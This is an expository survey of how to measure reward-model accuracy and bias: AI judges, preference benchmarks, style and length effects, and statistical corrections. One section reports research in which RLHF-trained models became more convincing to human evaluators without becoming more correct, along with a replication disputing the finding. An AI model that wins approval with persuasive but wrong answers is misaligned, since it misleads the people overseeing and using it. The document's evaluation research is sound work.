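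Measuring other models against a single AI judge also makes the judge's own mistakes look like errors the models share. If the judge overrates an answer, every model compared with it seems to underrate that answer. If the judge has the same bias as the models, the comparison doesn't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference can solve the first problem, provided the two references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. They consider this independence most credible when the references use different mechanisms, such as an exact answer check and an AI judge, rather than being two similar language models.

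### When human approval and known answers diverge

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can teach a model to win people's approval without being right more often. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a QuALITY passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a set of programming challenges with tests.

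They trained the reading policy twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

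The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after RLHF |
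|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, human approval of the three policies' outputs rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With only the evaluators' labels, a developer would have concluded that all three policies had improved. Carelessness does not explain the evaluators' errors, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after it.

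As a check, the team trained policies directly on the known answers. These policies became more accurate, and the rate at which people approved their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

A later replication casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could reward only persuasiveness.

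The replicators repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer found the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passages accounts for most of the improvement.

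Even with the cut passages, the newer model did not show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text may not be the only reason for the first result. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

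The evaluators' error rates are still valid measurements of how people judged those outputs. They show that approval and correctness can diverge, but not how often normal training causes this. Both teams needed QuALITY's answer key, one to make the original finding and the other to identify the problem with it.

### The objection that preference is the target

Developers build chatbots for people to use, so if most users prefer longer answers, perhaps nothing else determines whether longer is better. If so, a researcher who calls the preference a bias is just promoting their own taste, and a gold signal is one more opinion, from fewer people. Coyne's third role for annotators, in which they have the authority to decide how a system should behave, supports this view.

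There is evidence that a preference for longer answers can be a real taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, in which 1,396 people said what mattered to them in an AI model's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. Length was among the features most clearly associated with the ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even when the comments came from other conversations, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more.

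People treat some of their own judgements as mistakes. The shoppers in Liang's experiment lowered their ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 once they learned what they had bought. The test was whether the product met the shopper's requirement, which did not depend on a researcher's taste.

Ratings can also depend on things other than the answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. Since the text was identical, not every vote can be treated as a preference between answers.

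Both developers and users state aims beyond approval. OpenAI wanted truthful answers from InstructGPT, and PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual accuracy at 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness among the seven qualities studied. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality high priority favoured chatbots that other participants perceived as having it, but not answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. The text measures were crude, so this does not prove that the perceptions were wrong. Hosking's results show how they could be wrong. People who sincerely want accurate answers can still reward ones that only sound accurate, which is an error by their own standard.

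The objection holds where no fact would change the person's mind. Nobody can show a reader that they are wrong to like bulleted lists or a warm tone. A preference for length can be mistaken or simply a matter of taste. Someone who chose a long answer because it looked thorough might reverse the choice on learning that the extra paragraphs were repetition, while someone who enjoys a leisurely explanation would not. The second person has made no error that a gold signal could detect, so the developer should ask instead whether the annotators' tastes resemble those of the users. A developer may still discourage flattery that users knowingly enjoy, but that is a choice about product behavior, not a correction of mistaken labels.

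### From checkable tasks to open-ended answers

Only some of the questions people ask chatbots have known answers. Yan and colleagues had to exclude proofs and open-ended questions from their benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice, where there is rarely a known correct answer. Developers therefore need to know whether the presence or absence of a bias on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

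Finding a bias in one domain is better evidence about other domains than failing to find one. A reward model applies the same scoring function to every prompt, so overvaluing length in mathematics is reason to suspect that it does so elsewhere. But it may rely on length only when it can't rank the answers by content. Suppose it can correctly rank 95% of mathematics pairs by content but only 60% of open-ended pairs, and picks the longer answer in the rest. Where the longer answer is worse, it will be wrong on 5% of the mathematics pairs and 40% of the open-ended ones, so a test on mathematics alone would make the bias look negligible.

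Evidence is mixed on whether results from one kind of task carry over to another. After training only on shopping conversations, Liang's hindsight model improved from 0.44 to 0.50 on a general test of avoiding made-up information, while the model trained on immediate feedback fell to 0.43. Some of the benefit of better feedback therefore carried over beyond shopping, though these models were trained policies, not reward models. By contrast, Afrin and Shihab's two reward models agreed moderately on mathematics and not at all on open-ended prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers differed between factual and moral claims, and the direction of the difference depended on the dataset.

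Developers can create comparisons with a known answer for some open-ended questions by planting an error in a sound response, such as a wrong dose in a paragraph of medical advice. They then know which version is better, but the comparison covers only that kind of error. For most other open-ended questions, they have to rely on experts. They can first test the experts on questions with known answers, using wrong responses that are long, confident or flattering. Experts who reject these responses are more credible on questions that nobody can check, but they may not do as well there.

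## External benchmarks and where their labels come from

Instead of making a gold signal themselves, developers can use test sets for reward models that other groups publish. The labels in an external benchmark may not be independent of the developer's training labels, even though the benchmark's builders had no part in training the model. If a developer trained on labels from GPT-4, and the builders also asked GPT-4 which answer was better, both sets of labels contain GPT-4's errors. A developer therefore needs to know how the builders chose the better answer.

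*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 17 public datasets by the origin of their labels. Nine use people's choices, two use labels from AI models, and six use the benchmark builders' own criteria, which range from exact answer checks to the verdicts of AI judges. The origin of the labels affects which answers win. The wordier answer tends to win in Nectar, which AI models labelled, but tends to lose in a dataset whose labels record only whether an answer is correct.

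### Labels from known answers

That second set is part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four language models answered them, producing 32 answers per prompt, and each test's own checker marked the answers. The team generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. This left 2,555 prompts. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

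A preference for long answers cannot affect these labels, because the checker does not reward length. The same model wrote all 32 answers, so a reward model also cannot do well by recognising which chatbot wrote each one, a shortcut Verhoeven and colleagues found with PRISM. Frick and colleagues' baseline, which ranked answers only by length, chose the correct answer in 46% of pairs on average and in only 31% of programming pairs. The best reward model in 2024 averaged 69%. Two well-known reward models did worse than chance on programming, at 44% and 49%.

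*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) similarly turns difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. The benchmark presents each pair to an AI judge in both orders, so that a preference for the first answer is not mistaken for good judgement. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models initially scored between 59% and 64%. VerifyBench also relies on known answers, but it tests how well a checker compares a response with the answer key.

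Other benchmarks get their labels from how their builders made the answers. *RewardBench*, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its builders looked for pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one answer, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement lists four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

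Not every RewardBench label has such a clear reason. Cao and colleagues reproduce a pair about why a second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. The rejected answer says briefly that the pan is already hot. The preferred answer also discusses leftover batter, oil and the type of pan. Some readers would choose the short answer, and neither choice would be a factual mistake. A reward model that has learned its annotators' preference for longer answers would count as correct on this pair.

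### How RewardBench 2 mixes its sources

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick one good answer from four. The labels come from several sources:

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree, and the builders spot-checked the results |
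| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter u, and people reviewed every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers suggested the label, and people reviewed every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria, and people reviewed every item |
| Focus | 495 | The bad answers respond to an altered prompt, and people reviewed the method but not every item |
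| Ties | 102 | The builders wrote questions with several correct answers by hand |

The instruction-following labels are the most clearly independent, because a program assigns them using checks that prose style doesn't affect, such as searching for the letter u. The factuality labels are the least clearly independent, because they depend on two AI judges agreeing, which removes many errors but not the ones the judges share. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 5.2% will be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a correlation close to 0.4 for judges from different companies. For a developer who trains on AI labels, the factuality score is therefore weaker evidence about biases that AI models share.

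Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. Part of the difference arises because the model must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. If a model has a 95% chance of ranking the good answer above any one bad answer, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the good answer above all three only 86% of the time (0.95³). Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, scored one reward model both ways, leaving out the Ties domain. The model ranked 95.0% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four answers only 87.6% of the time. The two benchmarks' percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and a drop between them is not by itself evidence of a hidden bias.

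### Labels from another crowd

PPE's other part contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answers come from 20 chatbots. These voters did not follow the developer's guidelines, so their votes can reveal a bias that the guidelines caused. If a developer's instructions led annotators to reward excessive hedging, as OpenAI suspected with InstructGPT, a reward model that learned to favor hedging would disagree with Arena voters who prefer plain answers.

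Combining many people's votes averages out individual quirks but not shared biases. Frick and colleagues argue that it gives an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Arena's users like, but it does not make the votes a gold signal for accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid moral or interpersonal claims. If a developer's annotators have the same tendency, a reward model that has learned this tendency will score well on both the in-house pairs and PPE's.

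Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use Arena's votes differently, comparing whole chatbots instead of single pairs. Arena gives each chatbot an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that predicts how often it will beat another:

expected win rate of O against R = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

The researchers had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the same 805 questions. Chatbots with higher Elo ratings generally got higher scores. But the reward models overrated a few, notably a version of Google's Gemma 2 that its makers had tuned on preference data. Some of its scores were higher than those of chatbots that voters ranked well above it.

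Zhu and colleagues measure the gap by dividing the difference between the two win rates by the larger of the expected win rate and one minus that rate. Suppose a chatbot is rated 100 points below its rival, so it should win 36% of the time, but the reward model's scores imply that it wins 75%. The mismatch is (0.75 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.61. For the tuned Gemma model against GPT-4o mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models.

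The team then added a constant to the overrated chatbot's scores so that its win rate agreed with Elo, relabelled the pairs accordingly, and trained each reward model further on them. Average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, rose for every model except the one with the smallest mismatch, four of the five in all. But on pairs where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose for two models and fell for three. This is consistent with a limit of the method, which corrects a reward model towards the voters' preferences, including any shared preference for style.

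### One answer in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, or in the safety section an appropriate and an inappropriate one. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that it had a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The labels depend on the content of the original answers, so a person's preference for headings cannot change them.

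One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The short correct answer describes it that way, and the short incorrect answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect answer 4.47. When the incorrect answer ended with a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66, so the model preferred it to the short correct answer.

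To see how this affects the benchmark, suppose that detail adds the same 0.19 points to the correct answer, and that Markdown adds another 0.10 to either. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

| Correct answer | Against short incorrect answer (4.47) | Against detailed incorrect answer (4.66) | Against incorrect answer with Markdown (4.76) |
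|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4.48) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Detailed (4.67) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Detailed with Markdown (4.77) | Right | Right | Right |

RM-Bench reports accuracy separately for Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in the Normal ones, and the plainer style in the Hard ones. This reward model gets all three Easy and all three Normal comparisons right, but all three Hard ones wrong. Its average of 67% hides that style outweighs correctness whenever the two conflict.

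A reward model that judged only content would score the same in all three groups, assuming that the rewriting left the content unchanged. The gap between Easy and Hard has an exact interpretation. Each Easy comparison has a Hard counterpart in which the two answers swap styles. A model that is right on the first and wrong on the second has chosen the more elaborate answer both times. One that is wrong on the first and right on the second has chosen the plainer answer both times. If it is right on both or wrong on both, the difference cancels out. Therefore

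Easy accuracy − Hard accuracy = share where the elaborate style wins both times − share where the plain style wins both times

The top model in 2024, an early Skywork reward model, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It therefore chose the more elaborate answer, regardless of which answer was correct, in at least 42% of the swapped comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B had the opposite bias, with 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. Ranking by Hard accuracy alone would have put SOLAR far above the Skywork model, although SOLAR's average was lower (64.8% against 70.1%).

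Reducing a style bias does not necessarily make a reward model better at recognising correct answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on the three groups, then reweighted the pairs to improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but its average accuracy barely changed (66.9% to 66.4%).

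RM-Bench controls style imperfectly. In the chat section, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a preference for longer answers lowers a reward model's score even on Normal comparisons. The short version of an incorrect answer could also omit the sentence that contained the error, leaving an answer that is labelled incorrect but has no error in it. The benchmark varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model could score well on it and still favour flattery or confident mistakes.

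### Other tests of style and wording

JudgeBiasBench (2026) covers some of these other features. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used seven of its subsets, which test for biases towards length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concrete detail. Each subset uses pairs in which the benchmark's builders rewrote a response.

The same team also built Arena-StyleConflict, a test without rewritten text, from Chatbot Arena votes. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

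When pairs are selected because voters chose the shorter answer, a length bias among the voters makes the selected labels more trustworthy, since a voter who likes long answers probably had a good reason to choose a short one. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the annotators chose the shorter answer only 100 times and were right every time. Random errors make the selected labels less trustworthy. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and voters make random errors on 15%. They will choose the shorter answer 255 times correctly and 105 times by mistake. Of these 360 selected labels, 29% are wrong, so even a perfect reward model would score only 71%.

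Like any comparison with people's choices, Arena-StyleConflict can only show that a model overvalues length and formatting by more than the voters do.

Liu, Miao and colleagues ran five publicly available reward models on all three style tests:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
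| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The Skywork model did best on the first two tests but came fourth on the third. InternLM2 came last on JudgeBiasBench and first on Arena-StyleConflict. A high rank on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is robust to style in general.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy was 83.9% on safety questions but 31.5% on chat. The 60.0% in the table is an average over all prompts, and safety has more than three times as many prompts as chat. RM-Bench's own method weights the four subjects equally, which would put the model at 54.9%.

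Perturbation tests take a pair with a trusted label, make a change that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typing errors, and measure how the scores change. *Reward Auditor*, a framework for such tests, checks whether the reward model's confidence in the correct answer falls by more than chance would explain, and by how much. This can reveal a weakness before it affects accuracy. For example, if a change shrinks the score gap from 0.8 to 0.3, the model's confidence in the better answer falls from 69% to 57%, but accuracy stays the same because that answer still scores higher. The tester has to decide in advance which changes should not matter. This is easy for typing errors but harder for length, because an added paragraph can be useful.

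### The dispute over constructed labels

Frick and colleagues object to two common ways of building a benchmark. Some builders have an AI judge label the pairs and then ask people to verify the labels, which may introduce the preferences of both the judge and the people. Others make the bad answer by damaging the good one or altering the prompt. This makes the label clear, but the errors may differ from those language models make naturally, so a reward model that learns to spot them could still miss natural errors.

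Builders of constructed benchmarks argue that anyone can check the reasons for their labels. *RewardBench 2* also criticises labelling pairs by human or AI preference, because this turns a subjective choice into a target for developers. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise earlier constructed benchmarks because, when a strong model writes the good answer and a weak one writes the bad answer, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. To avoid this, they used GPT-4o to write both answers in most sections of their own benchmark, RM-Bench.

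These objections concern different faults. To find out whether a reward model has learned its annotators' bias, a developer needs labels free of that bias. A planted error is better evidence for this than another crowd's vote because its label can be indisputable, even if the error is unlike those in real use. To estimate how often the bias will cause mistakes in practice, the developer needs typical answers. Real pairs of chatbot answers can be typical, but their labels may be doubtful.

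PPE's correctness part and RM-Bench's mathematics and programming sections have both natural answers and checked labels, but they cover a narrow range of subjects. For those RM-Bench sections, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept a correct and an incorrect answer. RM-Bench has planted errors only in its chat section. On the Hard comparisons, where style favored the wrong answer, the five reward models in the table averaged 26% in chat, 32% in programming and 41% in mathematics. This is evidence that planted errors are not always obvious, but it does not show that they are harder to spot than natural ones, because the subjects differ in other ways.

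Builders can also re-check the items that top reward models fail. If they reviewed 50 such items and agreed with the benchmark's label on 49, most of the failures would be real mistakes by the models, although with so few items the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 11%. Any search that starts from disagreements, including this one, would miss cases like the pancake question, where a model may be marked correct because its preference matches the label.

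### Scores in October 2026

Nandakishore's October 2026 comparison included an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. That model ranked highest among open models of its type and size on the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. The table compares it with Qwen3-32B, a general language model acting as a judge, and with a rule that always picks the longest answer.

| Benchmark | Chance | Longest answer | Qwen3-32B | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B |
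|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 44.1% | 86.8% | 97.6% |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 25% | 22.3% | 73.2% | 87.6% |
| RM-Bench, average | 50% | 46.8% | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 46.7% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The best reward model averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench in 2024, and scores have since reached 92.3%. An average of 92.3% limits how large a style bias can be, because Hard accuracy must be at least about 77%, the value it would have if Easy and Normal accuracy were perfect. The original RewardBench is nearly saturated and can no longer separate the best models. JudgeBench leaves the most room for improvement.

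Picking the longest answer does worse than chance on all four benchmarks, so their correct answers tend to be shorter. But in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time. A reward model that falls back on length can therefore score higher on held-out pairs and lower on these benchmarks, though the drop may be small. The earlier reward model, which ranks 60% of pairs by content and guesses on the rest, scores 80%. If it picks the longer answer instead of guessing, and the longer answer is right 44.1% of the time, its score falls only to 77.6%. If it picks the shorter answer, its score rises to about 82.4%. The average score is therefore a weak test for length bias, and the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models can slightly raise it.

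Nandakishore also looked separately at pairs in which the correct answer was shorter. The Skywork model chose the longer answer in 8.2% of these pairs, compared with 34.2% for Qwen3-8B, a smaller general model. This breakdown is more informative than the overall scores for detecting a length bias.

### Leakage and narrow coverage

A reward model can also score high because its training data included the test questions. Liu, Miao and colleagues started with 77,004 usable pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, which many developers have used for training. About 13% of the pairs shared a prompt, or any run of 13 words, with one of their three style tests, and removing them left 66,850. Some of these matches may be stock phrases, but the overlap is too large to ignore.

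Leakage can hide a style bias as well as inflate a score. A reward model that has already learned the answer to a question can pick the right response without using length, so it will pass a test of length bias that it would fail on unfamiliar questions. *RewardBench 2* reduces the risk by using unreleased prompts and removing any that appear in 20 common tests of language models. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new Arena votes at any time. RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE's correctness part are more exposed to leakage because they reuse questions from well-known public tests.

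A benchmark also stops being an outside check when developers tune their models to it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench results to choose their training weights, so the improvement on its Hard comparisons was partly a result of that choice. The same model lost 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. A second set of weights raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

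Cao and colleagues give another example of how RM-Bench's style differences can raise scores. They had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and verbosity, and fitted weights to predict each dataset's labels from these comparisons. This raised average accuracy by 5.5 points across 17 datasets but by only 4.0 without RM-Bench, which implies a gain of about 29 points on RM-Bench. They attribute this to the clear style differences between its answers. In the full set of nine comparisons, no rule based on style alone can beat chance, because every style appears equally often on both sides. But always choosing the plainer answer scores 100% on the Hard comparisons, so developers should report all three groups.

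Even an unleaked benchmark covers only some of what people ask chatbots. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness in training, rather than whether a reward model reflects different users' preferences. More than half of PPE's Arena votes concern prompts in English. A developer whose users mostly want help with personal letters, or write in Korean, may find few similar prompts in any of these sets. Even with perfect labels, a benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy only on the mix of prompts and answers it contains.

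## Estimating true accuracy from a small set of independent labels

Benchmarks test a reward model on other people's prompts. To estimate its true accuracy on their own prompts, developers can collect independent labels for a small sample of held-out pairs and combine them with the cheap in-house labels they already have. In the earlier test set of 1,000 pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the annotators 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time, because the annotators wrongly chose the longer answer in 200 pairs. Suppose a developer doesn't know the 70% figure and can afford 200 independent labels.

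### Scoring the model on a random sample

The simplest approach is to draw 200 pairs at random, label them independently and ignore the in-house labels. On average the length rule will score 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, well below the held-out accuracy of 90%. A small audit is therefore enough to expose a large bias, but estimating accuracy to within ±3 points would take about 900 labels.

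If the independent labels contain random errors, the developer can apply the correction for independent errors, though the interval widens. With errors in 10% of the labels, the length rule would score 66% in the audit. The correction brings this back to 70% but raises the standard error to 4.2 points.

### Correcting the held-out accuracy

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sets of labels. The developer starts with the held-out accuracy on all 1,000 pairs and adds the average correction found in the audit:

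estimate = held-out accuracy + average of (s − s′) over the audited pairs

Here s is 1 if the model agrees with the independent label and 0 otherwise, and s′ is defined the same way for the in-house label. For the length rule, s − s′ is −1 on the 20% of pairs where the rule repeats the annotators' mistake and 0 on the rest, so the estimate is 90% minus 20 points, or 70%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, this kind of estimate is unbiased even when the cheap labels are biased, provided the audited pairs are a random sample.

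The standard error is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the audit alone. The developer would get the same improvement from about 50 more independent labels, so the 1,000 in-house labels add little. The 90% figure comes from the in-house labels and has a standard error of 1 point, but the 20-point correction comes only from the 200 audited pairs and has a standard error of 2.8 points. More in-house labels would not make the correction more precise.

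Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how much cheap labels can help. Let ρ be the correlation between s and s′. Even an unlimited supply of cheap labels cannot make the independent ones worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. They prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit using the same kind of random samples. For the length rule the limit is 1.35, so 200 independent labels can never be worth more than 270. If the annotators had wrongly chosen the longer answer in only 50 pairs, the limit would be 4.5. Cheap labels with a strong bias therefore save little, because they are wrong so often.

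Dorner and colleagues also prove that for two-way choices the limit is at most 2 when the cheap labels are no more accurate than the model under test. In their experiments with GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers, the limit always stayed below 2. They point out that the same applies to labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers. As reward models become more accurate than the annotators, in-house labels become less useful for measuring them.

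The correction can make an estimate worse. A perfect reward model agrees with every independent label, so an audit alone gives exactly 100%. The corrected estimate starts from the model's held-out accuracy of 80% and adds a correction of about 20 points, which introduces a standard error of 2.5 points. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the in-house labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance. In this case the best weight is 0. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many independent labels a study needs.

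### Why each model needs its own correction

The right correction is −20 points for the length rule and +20 points for the perfect model. A developer who measured the correction on the length rule and applied it to the perfect model would estimate the perfect model's accuracy at 60%, lower than the length rule's.

Another formula makes this mistake more tempting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating true accuracy as

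(A + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where A is the accuracy measured with the cheap labels, q₁ is the share of the model's right choices that those labels mark as right, and q₀ is the share of its wrong choices that they mark as wrong. When both equal 1 − e, this becomes the correction for independent errors. Because q₀ and q₁ seem to describe the labeller and not the model, a developer could save money by measuring them once. But a shared bias makes them depend on the model. For the length rule, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 1/3, which gives the correct 70%. The same values put the perfect model at 40%.

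Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. An AI judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
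| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Using separate labels for each model gave the right direction but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends checking q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model before trusting any correction. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

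### Auditing only the disagreements

Developers often need to know which of two reward models is better, not how accurate either one is. For that purpose, labelling pairs on which the models agree is wasteful. They are both right or both wrong on those pairs, so the label cannot affect the difference between them. On the others exactly one is right, so

difference in accuracy = share of pairs with a disagreement × (2w − 1)

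where w is the share of disagreements in which the model of interest is right.

The length rule and the perfect model disagree on 300 of the 1,000 pairs. The in-house labels agree with the length rule on 200 of these and with the perfect model on 100, so the worse model wins two to one. Independent labels agree with the perfect model on all 300. If two models were equally good, ten randomly chosen disagreements would all favour the same one only 0.2% of the time, so ten independent labels would be enough to identify the better model here.

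If models disagree on about 30% of pairs, a random audit needs about 33 labels to find ten disagreements. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows that comparing the models' choices first, and labelling only the pairs where they differ, divides the number of labels needed by the inverse of the disagreement rate, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The reduction is larger for similar models. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the audit needs about a tenth as many labels as random auditing.

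Small differences in accuracy still take many disagreements to detect. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs and the better one is right on 60 of those 100. Its accuracy is 2 points higher, but the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 points even after auditing all 100 disagreements.

To estimate a model's own accuracy, a developer has to relabel some of the pairs on which the model agrees with the annotators, as well as pairs on which it disagrees. Relabelling only the disagreements misses the errors that the model and the annotators share, and the length rule's score would stay at 90%. In a similar shortcut called discrepancy analysis, medical researchers give another test only to patients for whom a new test and an imperfect reference disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, advises against this method because it produces biased estimates.

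### Inferring error rates from agreement

Independent labels can be too costly or difficult to obtain, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes, and statisticians have long looked for ways to do without them. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates from how the annotators' labels agree and disagree. A year later Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests by giving both to two populations with different rates of disease. These are latent-class methods, which treat the correct label as a hidden category and infer it from the visible ones. In their basic form, they assume that errors are independent given the correct label.

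If two annotators each mislabel a share e of pairs, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree on 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the pairs. The two annotators in the earlier example were each wrong 20% of the time, so a correlation of 0.5 lowers their disagreement rate from 32% to 16%. A method that assumes independent errors will then infer an error rate of about 9%.

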